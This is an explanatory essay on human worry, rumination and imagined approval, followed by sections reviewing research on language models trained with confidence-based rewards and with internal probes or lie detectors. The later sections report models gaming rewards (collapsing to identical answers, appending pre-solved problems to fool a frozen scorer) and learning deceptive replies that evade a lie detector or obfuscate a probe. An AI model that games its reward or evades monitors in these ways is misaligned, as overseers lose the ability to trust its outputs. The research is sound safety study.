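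Evolutionary psychologists at UC Santa Barbara favour something like the second view. They propose that anticipated pride signals how much others would value an act, which helps people decide whether it is worth the effort. On this account, imagining the audience is part of making a decision, so people should do it most often when they are choosing what to do. Byrnes's account predicts that they will also do it often when there is nothing to decide, as when they are already wearing the jeans or rereading a finished post.

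### Limits on imagined admiration

People care whether they deserve admiration, which makes it harder to fake. In an exchange with a reader, Byrnes considered a mathematician who wants to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. He thinks the reward is some mixture of satisfied curiosity and other people's admiration. Byrnes expects the mathematician to refuse a pill that produces a false memory of having found the proof, because when they think about taking it now, they can see that it involves neither discovery nor admiration.

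In a harder case, someone offers to tell the mathematician the proof in secret and let them take the credit, so the admiration would be real. Byrnes thinks some people would accept, but many would not find the offer attractive. His explanation is that social rewards depend on everything a person is thinking. Someone imagining the applause is also thinking that they wouldn't have earned it, which can spoil the pleasure.

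This limits gaming only as long as the person remembers the truth. Someone who has persuaded themselves that they deserve the credit can enjoy it fully. People may therefore have an incentive to overestimate their own part in a success, for instance by dwelling on what they contributed and forgetting who helped.

Another reader asked why friends could not just admire one another endlessly. Byrnes replied that they do to some extent, but that admiration is most rewarding when the other person seems important and meeting them feels like it matters. People have less at stake with a friend who will admire them whatever they do, and they start to take that friend for granted. Byrnes does not say so, but his reply suggests that the rewards of imagined approval should fade unless something keeps the audience important, since an imagined admirer is even easier to please.

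The direct evidence for this is thin. The figure of 10,000 is a guess, and the example of the blog posts is one man's interpretation of his own urge. Byrnes says in a comment that, as far as he knows, science has not yet identified the groups of neurons he proposes for telling friends from enemies. His ideas on the subject are also changing quickly. In June 2026 he added a note to an earlier essay, *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, warning that very little of it is still worth reading.

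A more basic difficulty is that people often imagine an unkind audience. Shy people may spend much of a party picturing how awkward they look. Byrnes can explain why this hurts, since approval reward covers disapproval too, but he cannot explain by reward alone why they keep doing it. If people picture others' reactions because it is pleasant, those who find it unpleasant should stop.

### Worry as a way of avoiding something worse

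Rumination and worry raise the same difficulty. People who worry a great deal usually say it makes them miserable. Gaming has to improve what an innate circuit reads, so a habit that only hurts would not qualify. A painful habit could still qualify, however, if the alternative were worse.

The psychologist Thomas Borkovec argued that worry, which consists mostly of words, protects people from vivid images. An anxious parent might think "what if there's been an accident?" without picturing the wreck, and a sentence produces a weaker bodily reaction than a picture. If Borkovec is right, each switch from images to words brings a little relief, which strengthens the habit of worrying.

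He and Senqi Hu tested part of this in *The Effect of Worry on Cardiovascular Response to Phobic Imagery* (1990). People who were afraid of public speaking repeatedly imagined giving a speech. Before each image, some worried, while others thought about something neutral or relaxing. Heart rate rose less in those who had worried than in those who had thought about something neutral, but the worriers did not report less fear.

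On this account, worry comes close to gaming because it reduces the heart's response without making the speech any safer. It could also keep the fear from fading. Calmly going over a feared event can weaken the fear, as in imagined extinction, but someone who always switches to words before the image becomes vivid may never get that benefit. However, in the aphantasia study, fear also faded in people who could not form vivid images, so thinking in words does not by itself seem to prevent extinction. Perhaps worriers fail to benefit because they keep moving from one feared event to the next, whereas the volunteers stayed with a single stimulus.

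Michelle Newman and Sandra Llera interpret the heart-rate result differently. In *A Novel Theory of Experiential Avoidance in Generalized Anxiety Disorder* (2011), they argue that worry raises distress in advance rather than reducing it, so that distress increases less when something bad happens. The people who had worried before imagining a speech may have reacted less because they were already tense. Newman and Llera think that people with generalised anxiety disorder, who worry excessively about many things, especially dislike a sudden change from feeling fine to feeling terrible.

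In their 2010 paper, *Effects of Worry on Physiological and Subjective Reactivity to Emotional Stimuli*, people with and without the disorder worried, relaxed or thought about something neutral, then watched frightening, sad and funny film clips. Worry made people feel bad straight away, but the frightening and sad clips then made them feel little worse. People who had relaxed reacted more strongly to those clips. In their later experiment, people with the disorder were more likely than others to say worrying had helped them cope with the films.

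### What the insurance costs

An example with invented numbers illustrates when worrying in advance would be worthwhile. Suppose someone is waiting a day for medical results. Their mood is 0 if they stay calm and −4 if they worry, and bad news will take it to −6 either way. Worrying therefore lowers their mood by 4 points for the day, but it reduces the drop on hearing bad news from 6 points to 2.

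If people cared only about how bad they felt, worrying would never pay. Suppose they also dislike the fall itself, and that the cost of a fall of d points is kd², so that large falls are disproportionately bad. If the probability of bad news is q, worrying saves them on average

qk(6² − 2²) = 32qk

When q is 0.1, this exceeds the penalty of 4 only if k is above 1.25. A fall of 6 points would then carry a penalty of at least 45, more than seven times the penalty for spending a whole day at −6. Few people can dislike a shock that much. But if the person believes that bad news is as likely as not, q is 0.5 and k only has to exceed 0.25, which makes the penalty for the fall about 9. That is more plausible.

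So worrying as protection against sudden drops in mood makes sense mainly for people who overestimate the danger or are unusually sensitive to such drops. Others may still get into the habit, because people learn from what follows a thought rather than by calculating averages. In this example, the news is good nine times in ten, and the worrier's mood then rises from −4 to 0. That relief comes right after a long period of worry and could reinforce it, although the worry did nothing to make the news good.

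### Attention that nobody chose

Byrnes explains anxious thoughts without any such reward. In *Valence & Beliefs* he describes a parent whose child has missed a curfew. The parent thinks that the child may be injured, under arrest or dead, searching for ways something terrible could have happened. On his usual account, people search like this only when they want to find an answer.

He thinks that most parents in this situation simply want the child to be safe, and that the case is a real exception to his rule. But he allows that a parent who had argued against letting the child go out might occasionally, in secret, want the child to be in danger, so as to be proved right.

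Byrnes's solution is to distinguish two kinds of attention. Attention is voluntary when a person attends to something because they want to, even if they wish they didn't want to. The brain's main reward-learning system controls voluntary attention through valence. All other attention is involuntary. He thinks a severe itch, for example, sends a signal to the brainstem that acts directly on the pathways controlling attention.

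He suggests that anxiety works the same way. The bodily feeling of anxiety forces the next thought to be about that feeling or whatever seems to be causing it. When the brain discards the thought of an injury because of its negative valence, the replacement must meet the same requirement, so the parent thinks of an arrest. If the requirement is strict enough, only one thought may meet it, and that thought returns every time the brain discards it.

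A feeling brought on by thought could also sustain itself. In a comment on *Social drives 2*, Byrnes says that wondering whether one is anxious can cause real anxiety, because the innate circuits may accept the learned prediction of anxiety. The anxiety would then draw attention back to itself, so the loop could continue even if the person gained nothing from it.

Readers of his work have offered other explanations. One suggested that ordinary motivation could drive the parent's search. When someone expects a disaster, even a vague idea of how to prevent it is an improvement, and a brain that responds to improvements would find that idea rewarding. The parent may be looking for a way to help, which requires imagining each disaster to plan for it.

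A reader suggested the other rival explanation, which is based on what an efficient mind would attend to. In this account, the brain estimates how much better things could become if it kept thinking about a subject, and attends to whichever subject has the highest estimate. A very unpleasant subject could then hold a person's attention because thinking about it might help. The valence of a thought would therefore be separate from how strongly it holds attention. The reader acknowledged that Byrnes's version might fit the neuroscience better.

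These explanations make different predictions. If attention follows expected importance, the parent should stop imagining accidents once further thought is clearly useless, for example because the police are already searching and have promised to call. If the bodily feeling keeps attention on the accidents, the parent should keep imagining them for as long as they feel anxious, and a drug that calmed the body should help even if the child is still missing. Everyday experience seems to favour Byrnes, since people often lie awake over things they can do nothing about. But the reader could answer that an anxious brain sometimes misjudges importance, because it overestimates what another hour of thinking would achieve.

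People also have some control when their attention is involuntary. *Neural correlates of suppressing and imagining future threat*, a brain-imaging study, cites earlier research in which people who repeatedly suppressed images of feared future events found those images less intrusive afterwards, though this depended on how stressed they were. If practice can weaken an intrusive thought, learning affects it at some point, even if the person did not choose to have the thought.

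### Thinking that fails to finish

Some recent computational accounts treat repetitive thinking as problem-solving that goes wrong. Rachel Bedder, Sashank Pisupati and Yael Niv (2023), in *Modelling Rumination as a State-Inference Process*, describe rumination as an attempt to work out what situation one is in. Someone whose friend has snubbed them might recall past meetings to decide whether the friendship is over. Each memory is evidence, and the person stops when they have enough to act on.

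In this model, long rumination is sometimes the best policy. A person should examine more memories when a mistake would be very harmful, when they already think the bad explanation is likely, or when the memories are more inconsistent than they expected. The thinking can continue without relief to sustain it, and any reward comes from the better decision at the end. This makes the idea that attention follows importance more precise, and it explains why people brood more over ambiguous events than clear ones.

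Peter Hitchcock and Michael Frank (2024), in *From Tripping and Falling to Ruminating and Worrying*, doubt that rumination has a single cause. They suggest that the brain reinforces both thoughts and movements, and controls them in much the same way. Tripping can result from a loose shoelace, poor balance or an uneven pavement. Similarly, a person may ruminate because they set themselves a question with no clear answer, have trouble carrying out or leaving a line of thought, or have failed to learn which mental habits help.

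Rumination is hard to correct because the feedback on it is late and ambiguous. If someone spends an evening thinking about a quarrel and feels better the next morning, it is unclear whether the thinking helped, sleep helped, or the quarrel was never serious. A useless mental habit can therefore last for a long time without providing any comfort.

Byrnes also believes that anxious thinking helps some people find flaws in their own plans that they would otherwise be reluctant to look for, though he doesn't recommend it.

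### Which forms of rumination soothe?

Rumination counts as self-soothing only if it makes a person feel better than they otherwise would and they keep doing it for that reason. Most rumination probably fails the first requirement. The parent at the window feels worse with every new possibility, and someone who goes over a snub for hours is usually looking for an answer and not finding one.

Worrying in words is the most plausible exception among the established theories. If a person turns to words whenever a frightening image begins to form, and the habit grows because the image fades, then they are soothing themselves in a limited way, though they may still feel bad. The public speaking experiment only partly supports this. Participants had a smaller bodily reaction but reported no less fear, and tension beforehand could explain the smaller reaction.

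The worry that Newman and Llera describe is better called self-protective. It makes people feel worse while it lasts but spares them a sudden drop in mood. If the innate circuits respond mainly to changes, this could still be gaming, because the person would have learned to avoid a bad reading without avoiding the bad event. It is not known whether the circuits work that way.

Rumination combined with imagined approval may be another exception. After an argument, people often replay it with better lines, and the imagined listeners take their side. This is a form of rumination, because the subject is distressing and the thinking is repetitive, but each replay may bring a small reward of the kind Byrnes describes, without settling the quarrel. If approval reward exists, this is the most likely place to find rumination that soothes, and the habit should be stronger in people who picture an audience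 than in those who only go over what was said.

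## Does an AI model rewarded for its own confidence become overconfident?

Researchers can choose what an AI model is rewarded for, but they cannot choose what a person's innate circuits reward, so in people they can only infer which mental habits those rewards have strengthened. Some researchers have trained language models with a reward that depends only on how certain the model is of its answer, or how often its answers agree with each other, and not on whether the answer is right. This is the closest artificial counterpart of wishful thinking, because the model earns more reward for being more certain even when the evidence has not changed.

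A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Developers often improve such models at mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct answer. Someone has to supply the correct answers or a way of checking them, which is expensive and may be impossible for questions that human experts can't answer. Models are often less confident when they lack the relevant knowledge, so rewarding confidence looks like a cheaper substitute.

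### Three measures of certainty

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used a measure called self-certainty. For an answer of n tokens it is

−(1 / n|V|) Σₜ Σⱼ log(|V| pₜ(j))

where |V| is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary and pₜ(j) is the probability it gives token j at position t. Self-certainty is zero when every token is equally likely, and it grows as the probability concentrates on a few of them.

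Another common reward is negative entropy,

−(1 / n) Σₜ Hₜ, with Hₜ = −Σⱼ pₜ(j) log pₜ(j)

The entropy Hₜ is large when the model spreads its probability over many tokens and zero when it is sure of one. Both rewards come from the model's internal probabilities. Majority agreement uses only finished answers. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer earns 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise.

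Suppose a question has four possible answers, each a single token, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy is 1.28 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). Training then sharpens the probabilities to 0.97 and three of 0.01. The entropy falls to 0.17 nats, self-certainty rises from 0.12 to 2.08, and the most probable answer's expected reward for majority agreement also rises. But the same answer is still the most probable, and the model has learned nothing about the question.

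Accuracy can still improve. Suppose the original probabilities were accurate across many such questions, so the four answers were right 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. A model that picks answers at random according to those probabilities is right 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 30% of the time. After sharpening, it nearly always picks the most probable answer and is right about 39% of the time.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show why training leads to this kind of sharpening. If p is the probability of the majority answer, the best the model can do in one round is to raise it to

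p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the previous version of the model. With β at 1, a probability of 0.4 would rise to 0.64, then 0.83, 0.93 and 0.97. Real training takes smaller steps, but as long as the same answer keeps winning the vote, its probability approaches 1. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result and points out that it holds whether or not the winning answer is correct.

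He and colleagues trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with an entropy reward. The model's preferred answer switched between right and wrong on only three of them. On the other 22, the model just became more confident in the answer it already preferred.

### The early gains

The first results were impressive. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about three billion adjustable parameters, on 7,500 mathematics problems with self-certainty as the only reward. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, rose from 54.4% to 61.2%. The same model trained with correct answers reached 63.6%. Neither training run included programming, but on a programming test, self-certainty training raised the model's score from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training with correct answers lowered it to 8.5%.

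Part of the gain may have little to do with reasoning. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sorted the same model's MATH500 answers by whether they were correct and whether they followed the required format. Before training, the model answered 291 problems correctly but got no credit for 31 of them because it broke the format. After 20 training steps, it answered 289 correctly and broke the format on only one. Its score therefore rose although it solved no more problems. By step 40, correct answers had fallen to 261, according to the paper's breakdown (the printed total, 235, seems to be the number of wrong answers).

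Confidence can also help a model finish. In one example, Qwen3-1.7B had to find the remainder when a long polynomial is divided by x² − 1. Before training, it found the right answer, −13x + 3, but kept generating text about whether to write it another way until it ran out of space. After 80 steps with an entropy reward, it wrote a short solution, added the x terms incorrectly, and gave −5x + 3 without checking. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a shift from underconfidence to overconfidence. Words such as "but", "wait" and "perhaps", which often introduce a second look, became rarer as training went on.

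Models that start out more uncertain improve more. Zhang and colleagues blended a base model with a version trained to follow instructions, in various proportions. The blends with high initial entropy improved, while those with low entropy barely did. The instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-3B only got worse on MATH500, falling from 63.6% to 49.6% after 80 steps.

Some gains from label-free training may be spurious. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) notes that a model can improve under meaningless rewards, or because its original training data included the test questions, and says it is still unsettled when label-free training works. Zhao and colleagues have some evidence against both explanations. Random rewards severely damaged their model. Rewarding self-certainty raised the mathematics score of OLMo-2, a model whose training data are public, from 30.2% to 37.2%, almost exactly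 as much as rewarding correct answers did.

### From early gains to collapse

The gains often disappear with longer training. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, rewarding self-certainty raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on MATH500 from 52.4% to 58.3% after 20 steps, but by step 80 the score had dropped to 45.4%. Zhao and colleagues trained the same model on the same problems for 58 steps and saw no such decline, which is hard to reconcile with this result. The settings differed slightly, and self-certainty seems to be sensitive to them. In Zhao and colleagues' own tests, tripling the learning rate was enough to make a larger model deteriorate.

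He and colleagues tried to find settings that would prevent the decline. They compared five rewards on about 17,000 competition problems and tuned each separately. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, because every extra token lowers that probability. Entropy rewards led to repetition, since a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Self-certainty and majority agreement held up longest.

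Majority agreement produced the most extreme result. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used it as the reward to train a seven-billion-parameter model already specialised in mathematics. When the model trained on the competition problems, its accuracy on separate tests rose for roughly 400 to 600 steps, at first about as fast as when correct answers determined the reward, and then fell sharply. By the end, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question, which maximised the reward because identical answers always agree.

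*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that a model trained on science questions correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. On a question about a spinning wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. All its attempts agreed on 0, so each earned the full reward.

For accuracy to fall near zero, training on some problems must change the answers to others. If training only sharpened the answers to each problem separately, and the majority answer was initially right on 60% of the problems, accuracy should approach 60% and stay there. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) traces the collapse to a change that all the problems share. Removing this shared component from the model's output prevented collapse, and putting it back caused collapse again. The effect grew with the number of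 problems and with the model's initial entropy, so the uncertain models that could gain most from this training may also be the most likely to collapse.

Errors also reinforce themselves when the votes come from a model that is still changing. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), the majority answers became steadily less accurate before the model's performance dropped. When the experimenters removed the wrong majority answers from training, performance stayed stable, which suggests that these answers were the main cause of the drop.

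### Is the model overconfident?

A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives an 80% probability are right 80% of the time. In the sharpening example, the model originally gave its favourite answer a 40% probability and was right 40% of the time, so it was perfectly calibrated. After sharpening, it gives the same answer a 97% probability but is still right only 40% of the time, so it is overconfident by 57 points. Yet its accuracy when it picks answers at random according to its own probabilities has risen by 9 points. Better scores early in training therefore don't rule out growing overconfidence.

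Zhao and colleagues measured how well self-certainty separates right answers from wrong ones, which is related to overconfidence but different. Training on self-certainty made the model more confident overall, but its self-certainty also separated right answers from wrong ones better than in the original model or the one trained with correct answers. A model can separate them well and still be badly calibrated. If it gave its right answers a probability of 0.99 and its wrong ones 0.95, it would tell them apart perfectly but be far too sure of the wrong ones. Training with correct answers also raised the model's confidence, so a rise alone doesn't show overconfidence.

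After a collapse, a model is more clearly overconfident, at least if agreement counts as confidence, because all its attempts agree on an answer that is almost never right. But other measures of confidence can give a different result. The collapsed model of Shafayat and colleagues was consistent in its final answer but highly unpredictable in the text leading up to it, so a reward based on entropy would have scored much of that text as uncertain. Training seems to increase the kind of certainty that the reward measures, but not necessarily other kinds.

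### Fixing the scorer or fixing the answers

Zhao and colleagues found that a frozen copy of the original model was easier to game than a scorer that changed along with the model, the opposite of what one might expect. After about 100 steps with the frozen scorer, the model learned to append a second problem, already solved, to its answer. The frozen scorer rated this easy extra text as highly certain, so the reward rose while accuracy collapsed. Training remained stable with the scorer that changed.

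That comparison does not show that updating the scorer removes the problem. Even with the updated scorer, training broke down at the start when the same researchers first tried their method on larger models. The seven-billion-parameter model already tended to solve a problem and then go on to an unrelated one, and training made this worse. The researchers stabilised training with a simpler prompt, a lower learning rate and more answers per question.

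Freezing did help when Shafayat and colleagues froze the answers instead of the scorer. They had the original model vote once on every problem, then trained the model by rewarding agreement with those stored votes. Performance was about as good as with continually updated votes, and much more stable. The two findings are compatible because a model can earn reward from a frozen scorer with any text the scorer rates as certain, but can match a stored answer only by giving that answer. A model that always says 0 would earn nothing on a problem whose stored answer is 68.4. The stored answers can still be wrong, but they cannot drift during training towards whatever is easiest for the model to repeat.

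### Other remedies

The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy collapses. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at about the same step on several tests, so measuring it on 1% of the training problems, with known answers, was enough to tell when to stop. They also delayed the collapse by training on the easiest third of the problems, which they chose without using any answers by picking those on which the original model's attempts agreed most.

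Training on very few problems can also prevent collapse. In experiments by He and colleagues, training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. With so few problems, a model can settle on an answer to each without changing how it answers everything else. Once all its attempts at a problem agree, they earn the same reward, so training no longer favors one attempt over another. Training on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong still improved scores on other tests. The improvement cannot have come from learning those answers, but it may have come from better habits of writing answers.

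Other repairs change the signal but keep it internal:

- *Co-rewarding* (2025) rewards answers for agreeing across rephrased versions of a question, and this kept the votes accurate on three models for which plain majority agreement failed.
- *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) replaces average self-certainty with comparisons between answers at several levels of certainty, and reports better results than earlier internal rewards.

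Neither rules out the worst outcome in principle. A model that answers 0 to everything also answers 0 to rephrased questions.

Outside information addresses the cause more directly. *When Self-Belief Misleads* proposes obtaining correct answers for some of the problems. He et al. recommend tasks in which checking is much easier than solving. They had models combine given numbers to reach a target, then check their own solutions in a separate step. The model still graded itself, but arithmetic limited how inaccurate its grades could become. Around training step 200, the checks became less accurate as the model began to exploit them, but their accuracy recovered and performance kept improving.

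### How close is this to wishful thinking?

People who think wishfully and models rewarded for their own confidence can both become surer without better evidence, and both benefit from the certainty itself. Engelmann and colleagues found that paying people for accuracy helped mainly when they could gather more evidence. Models likewise do best when something external limits the reward. When training has collapsed, it clearly counts as gaming, because the agreement being rewarded rises while correctness falls. No experiment on human wishful thinking has yet established that it is gaming.

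But a wishful thinker wants a particular thing to be true, as the volunteers who dreaded a shock wanted to have seen the safe tilt. The model has no such preference, since it is rewarded equally for certainty about any answer. In this respect it is closer to the process described by Simon and Read's coherence theory, in which thoughts settle into a consistent pattern around an early leaning.

The model's learning rule also differs from the one Byrnes attributes to the brain, in which reward does not train the world-model directly. A language model first learns by predicting text, but reinforcement learning then changes the same connections that hold its knowledge. This makes the model more like Ned, whose brain responded to a frightening spider by becoming worse at recognising spiders.

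Continually updated votes resemble accept mode, in which the innate circuit sends a learned guess back as the truth. This loop would leave a biased forecast uncorrected in a brain, but it makes the bias worse in the language model, because the guess returns as a reward that strengthens it each time.

It is also unclear whether the model comes to hold anything like a false belief. The model that answered 0 had just written down the correct amount of sucrose, so its final answer had changed but its reasoning had not. Similarly, a person paid to name a particular dot might name it while still seeing the dots accurately. The polynomial example looks more like a change in reasoning, because the model stopped checking its work and made a mistake that checking might have caught.

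## What happens when an AI model is rewarded on what a probe reads inside it?

Confidence is easy to reward because it can be calculated directly from the probabilities a model assigns to its tokens. Honesty and factual accuracy have no such formula, but a model's internal activity may still carry information about them. Researchers look for this information with a probe, a small classifier that they train on the model's activations, which are the numbers its layers compute while it processes text. The probe's score can then serve as a reward. Finding the invented facts in a biography otherwise requires a person or a second model with web search, whereas scoring the same text with a probe costs very little money.

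### From activations to a reward

To build a probe, researchers start with texts whose labels they know, such as true and false statements. They run the model over each text and save the activations from one layer as a list of numbers, h. In the simplest kind of probe, they then choose weights w and a constant b so that

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

is close to 1 for texts with one label and close to 0 for texts with the other. The model itself does not change.

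A common measure of a probe's quality is AUROC, the chance that a random example with the property scores higher than a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. To use a probe as an alarm, researchers must also choose a threshold. Lowering a lie detector's threshold catches more lies but also flags more honest answers.

In reinforcement learning, the probe's score can be the whole reward or one factor in it. It can also influence the reward indirectly, by changing the labels used to train a separate reward model.

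A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, which may not be the property its designers had in mind. Suppose h contains only two numbers. The first is 1 when the answer to a sum is right and 0 when it is wrong, and the second measures how orderly the explanation is. In the training examples, every right answer has an orderliness of 1 and every wrong answer has 0. A probe with weights of 3 and 3 and a constant of −3 gives the right answers 0.95 and the wrong ones 0.05, so it separates them perfectly. But it also gives 0.95 to a wrong answer with an orderliness of 2.

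### Three ways to raise the score

If training raises the probe's score, the model may have acquired the property, so in the example its sums are now right. Or its internal representation may have shifted so that the first number is now 1, while the model still writes the same wrong sum. Or its outputs may have changed in a way that satisfies the probe, with more orderly explanations but sums that are still wrong.

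Models can learn to defeat internal monitors by shifting their representations or by producing outputs that merely satisfy the monitor. Both are forms of obfuscation, because the monitor's reading improves even though the property it is meant to measure is absent.

Checking the answers independently shows whether the model has improved. If it hasn't, researchers can run a saved copy of the original model on the new text and apply the probe there. If the text scores well in the trained model but badly in the original, that suggests training shifted the model's representation. If wrong answers score well in both, the text itself produces the high scores.

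The method of training affects which of these is likely. Let π(y) be the probability that the model writes response y, and r(y) the probe's score for it. The average reward is Σ π(y)r(y), and the change in the model's weights that raises it fastest has two parts:

∇ Σ π(y)r(y) = Σ r(y)∇π(y) + Σ π(y)∇r(y)

The sum with ∇π makes high-scoring responses more likely, while the sum with ∇r changes the activations that the probe reads so that the same responses score higher. Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the score as a constant and ignores ∇r. If the probe reads a frozen copy of the model, ∇r is zero. ∇r matters only when developers pass gradients through the probe into the model they are training, which changes the representation directly. Representations can also drift as a side effect of other learning.

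### Lie detectors and the price of a lie

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, tested a reward that favoured undetected lies. The dataset had about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply. A reply counted as deceptive if it directly contradicted the information the model was given. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable material to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened recently. The truthful reply admits the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

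The experiment imitates a developer with two kinds of human labeller. The expensive ones recognise lies, while the cheap ones prefer a lie to the truth unless a detector warns them. Cundy and Gleave used 5% of the examples, with correct labels, to train a probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. For the remaining examples, they gave a truthful reply a value of 1, an undetected lie a value of 2, and a detected lie a value of −1. A simulated labeller preferred a reply worth A to one worth B with probability

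e^A / (e^A + e^B)

The labeller therefore chose an undetected lie over the truth about 73% of the time. The same formula implies it would choose a detected lie about 12% of the time, although the paper reports 5%.

Cundy and Gleave then trained the model on these preferences in two ways. With GRPO, the model writes its own replies, and a reward model trained on the labels scores them. With DPO, the model learns only from the fixed pairs of replies.

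Under GRPO, the share of deceptive responses depended heavily on how many lies the detector caught. When it caught 95% of the lies in the dataset, 8% of the trained model's responses were deceptive. That share was 93% when the detector caught 57% of the lies. The change was abrupt, with more than 85% of responses deceptive once the detection rate fell below about 70% to 75%.

This is surprising at first, because a detector that catches 57% of lies should be enough to make lying unprofitable. If it catches a fraction t of them, a lie chosen at random has an average value of

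2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

which is less than the truth's value of 1 whenever t is above one third. At 57%, a random lie is worth only 0.29. But the model's lies were not random. It received a score for every response it tried, so training could favour the particular lies that the detector missed, and a lie that always escapes is worth 2. The detector's average performance on the original lies was therefore a poor guide to its performance after training.

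DPO gave the model much less opportunity to find such lies. With a detector that caught 82% of lies, 15% of the model's responses were deceptive, and the rate stayed below 25% at what Cundy and Gleave consider realistic detection rates. The rate rose gradually as the detector got worse, roughly in line with how often the labellers preferred lies. Cundy and Gleave think DPO may be largely unable to tailor the model's lies to the detector.

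The strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model, β, also affected deception under GRPO. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, deception fell towards zero as β increased. When β was below 0.05, about 90% of responses were undetected lies. With a detector that caught about 91%, β mattered much less.

The detector read only the original model's activations, so a shift in the trained model's representations could not itself have raised the reward. The undetected lies must have avoided detection through their wording. Many still scored well above truthful replies, just below the alarm threshold. A lower threshold would have caught them but also caused more false alarms.

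The honest outcomes also need some caution, because Llama had already been trained in honesty and may have kept that property in those runs rather than acquired it. It is also unclear what would happen in larger models. Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend across three sizes, but they point out that lie detectors tend to work better in larger models, while larger reward models should learn faster which rare lies go undetected. Consistent with the second point, a more accurate reward model generally led to more deception at the same detection rate.

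### A reward for correcting invented facts

Goodfire, a company that sells tools for reading the internal workings of AI models, reports a more favourable result, in which it has a commercial interest. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to make Google's Gemma-3-12B invent fewer facts. They collected Gemma's long answers to questions on subjects such as biography, law and medicine, and had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, check individual claims by searching the web. They then trained probes to predict Gemini's verdicts from Gemma's activations.

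One probe located factual claims, and a second estimated whether each claim was invented. When the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep, withdraw or correct it in a separate exchange. Two more probes scored the withdrawals and corrections, and Gemma's reward was based on the relevant score multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance. All the probe readings used for the reward came from a frozen copy of the original model.

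The headline figure is a 58% reduction in invented facts, but that is for the whole system and not for the trained model alone. Prasad and colleagues divide it into three parts:

- 10 percentage points came from Gemma inventing fewer facts in its ordinary answers.
- 35 points came from inserting corrections into an answer while Gemma was still writing it, which made later errors less likely.
- 13 points came from the corrections and withdrawals themselves, when the system chose the best of 32 attempts.

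Much of this reduction does not depend on the training. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the untrained model achieved a reduction comparable to the trained model's 31%, which was measured with the trained model's corrections kept out of the running text. The 10-point part is the best evidence that the model acquired the property, because it occurs without a probe running. It is also a side effect, since the reward applied only to how Gemma handled flagged claims.

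Gemma didn't reduce its errors by saying less, since its answers contained an average of 63.6 checkable claims before training and 63.4 after. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs, Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time, so general quality had hardly changed. However, Gemini also provided the labels used to train the probes and judged the final error rates, so these tests would miss any errors that both Gemini and the probes overlook. Prasad and colleagues did check many of the labels by hand.

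*Features as Rewards* also tested whether training had shifted the model's representations. In the one training run compared, the reward probes worked about as well on the trained model as on the frozen copy. Goodfire's summary, which has the same title, concludes that the model could change its behaviour far more easily than its representations. That goes further than the experiment supports. The probes read the frozen copy during training, so changing the representations would have earned no reward. The experiment therefore shows that the representations did not drift much by accident, but it does not show what training would have done to them if changing them could have earned reward.

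The probes detected information that the model did not express well when asked. Prasad and colleagues had Gemma rate its own corrections from 1 to 10 and used the ratings to choose among 256 attempts. Choosing with the probes instead gave a success rate nearly 15 points higher. Scoring the first 300 training steps with the probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

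### A probe that stopped tracking correctness

Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) found the opposite in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a student report for a Stanford course on reinforcement learning. They used a model with only half a billion parameters and gave it number puzzles, in which it had to reach a target using each given number exactly once. For example, it could make 62 from 97, 11 and 46 with 97 − 46 + 11. A simple program can check any answer, so the students could always compare the probe's score with whether the answer was correct.

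The model was first trained with the program's verdicts as the reward. A probe that read the activations at the end of the model's reasoning then predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.98. The probe was useful as long as its output wasn't used for training. Using it to choose the best of 16 attempts raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. When the model answered only the half of the cases in which the probe was most confident, it was right 98% of the time.

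Yeung and Ramaswamy then continued training with the probe's score as the only reward. Over 100 steps, the average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while accuracy fell 25 percentage points, from 57% to 32%. Accuracy stayed above 52% for the first 40 steps, so the problem was not obvious at first. On separate test problems, counting only the first answer in each response, accuracy fell 31 points. A second run started from a version of the model that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning, and its accuracy on the same test fell from 29.0% to 7.3%.

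The cause was similar to that of the orderly but wrong sums in the invented example. Correct solutions in the probe's training data tended to have a certain structured style, and the probe had learned to respond to it. Before training on the probe, 15% of responses strongly showed that style, and its correlation with correct answers was 0.32. After the second run, every response showed it and the correlation had dropped to 0.03. Training had changed the outputs in ways that raised the probe's score, while the arithmetic got worse.

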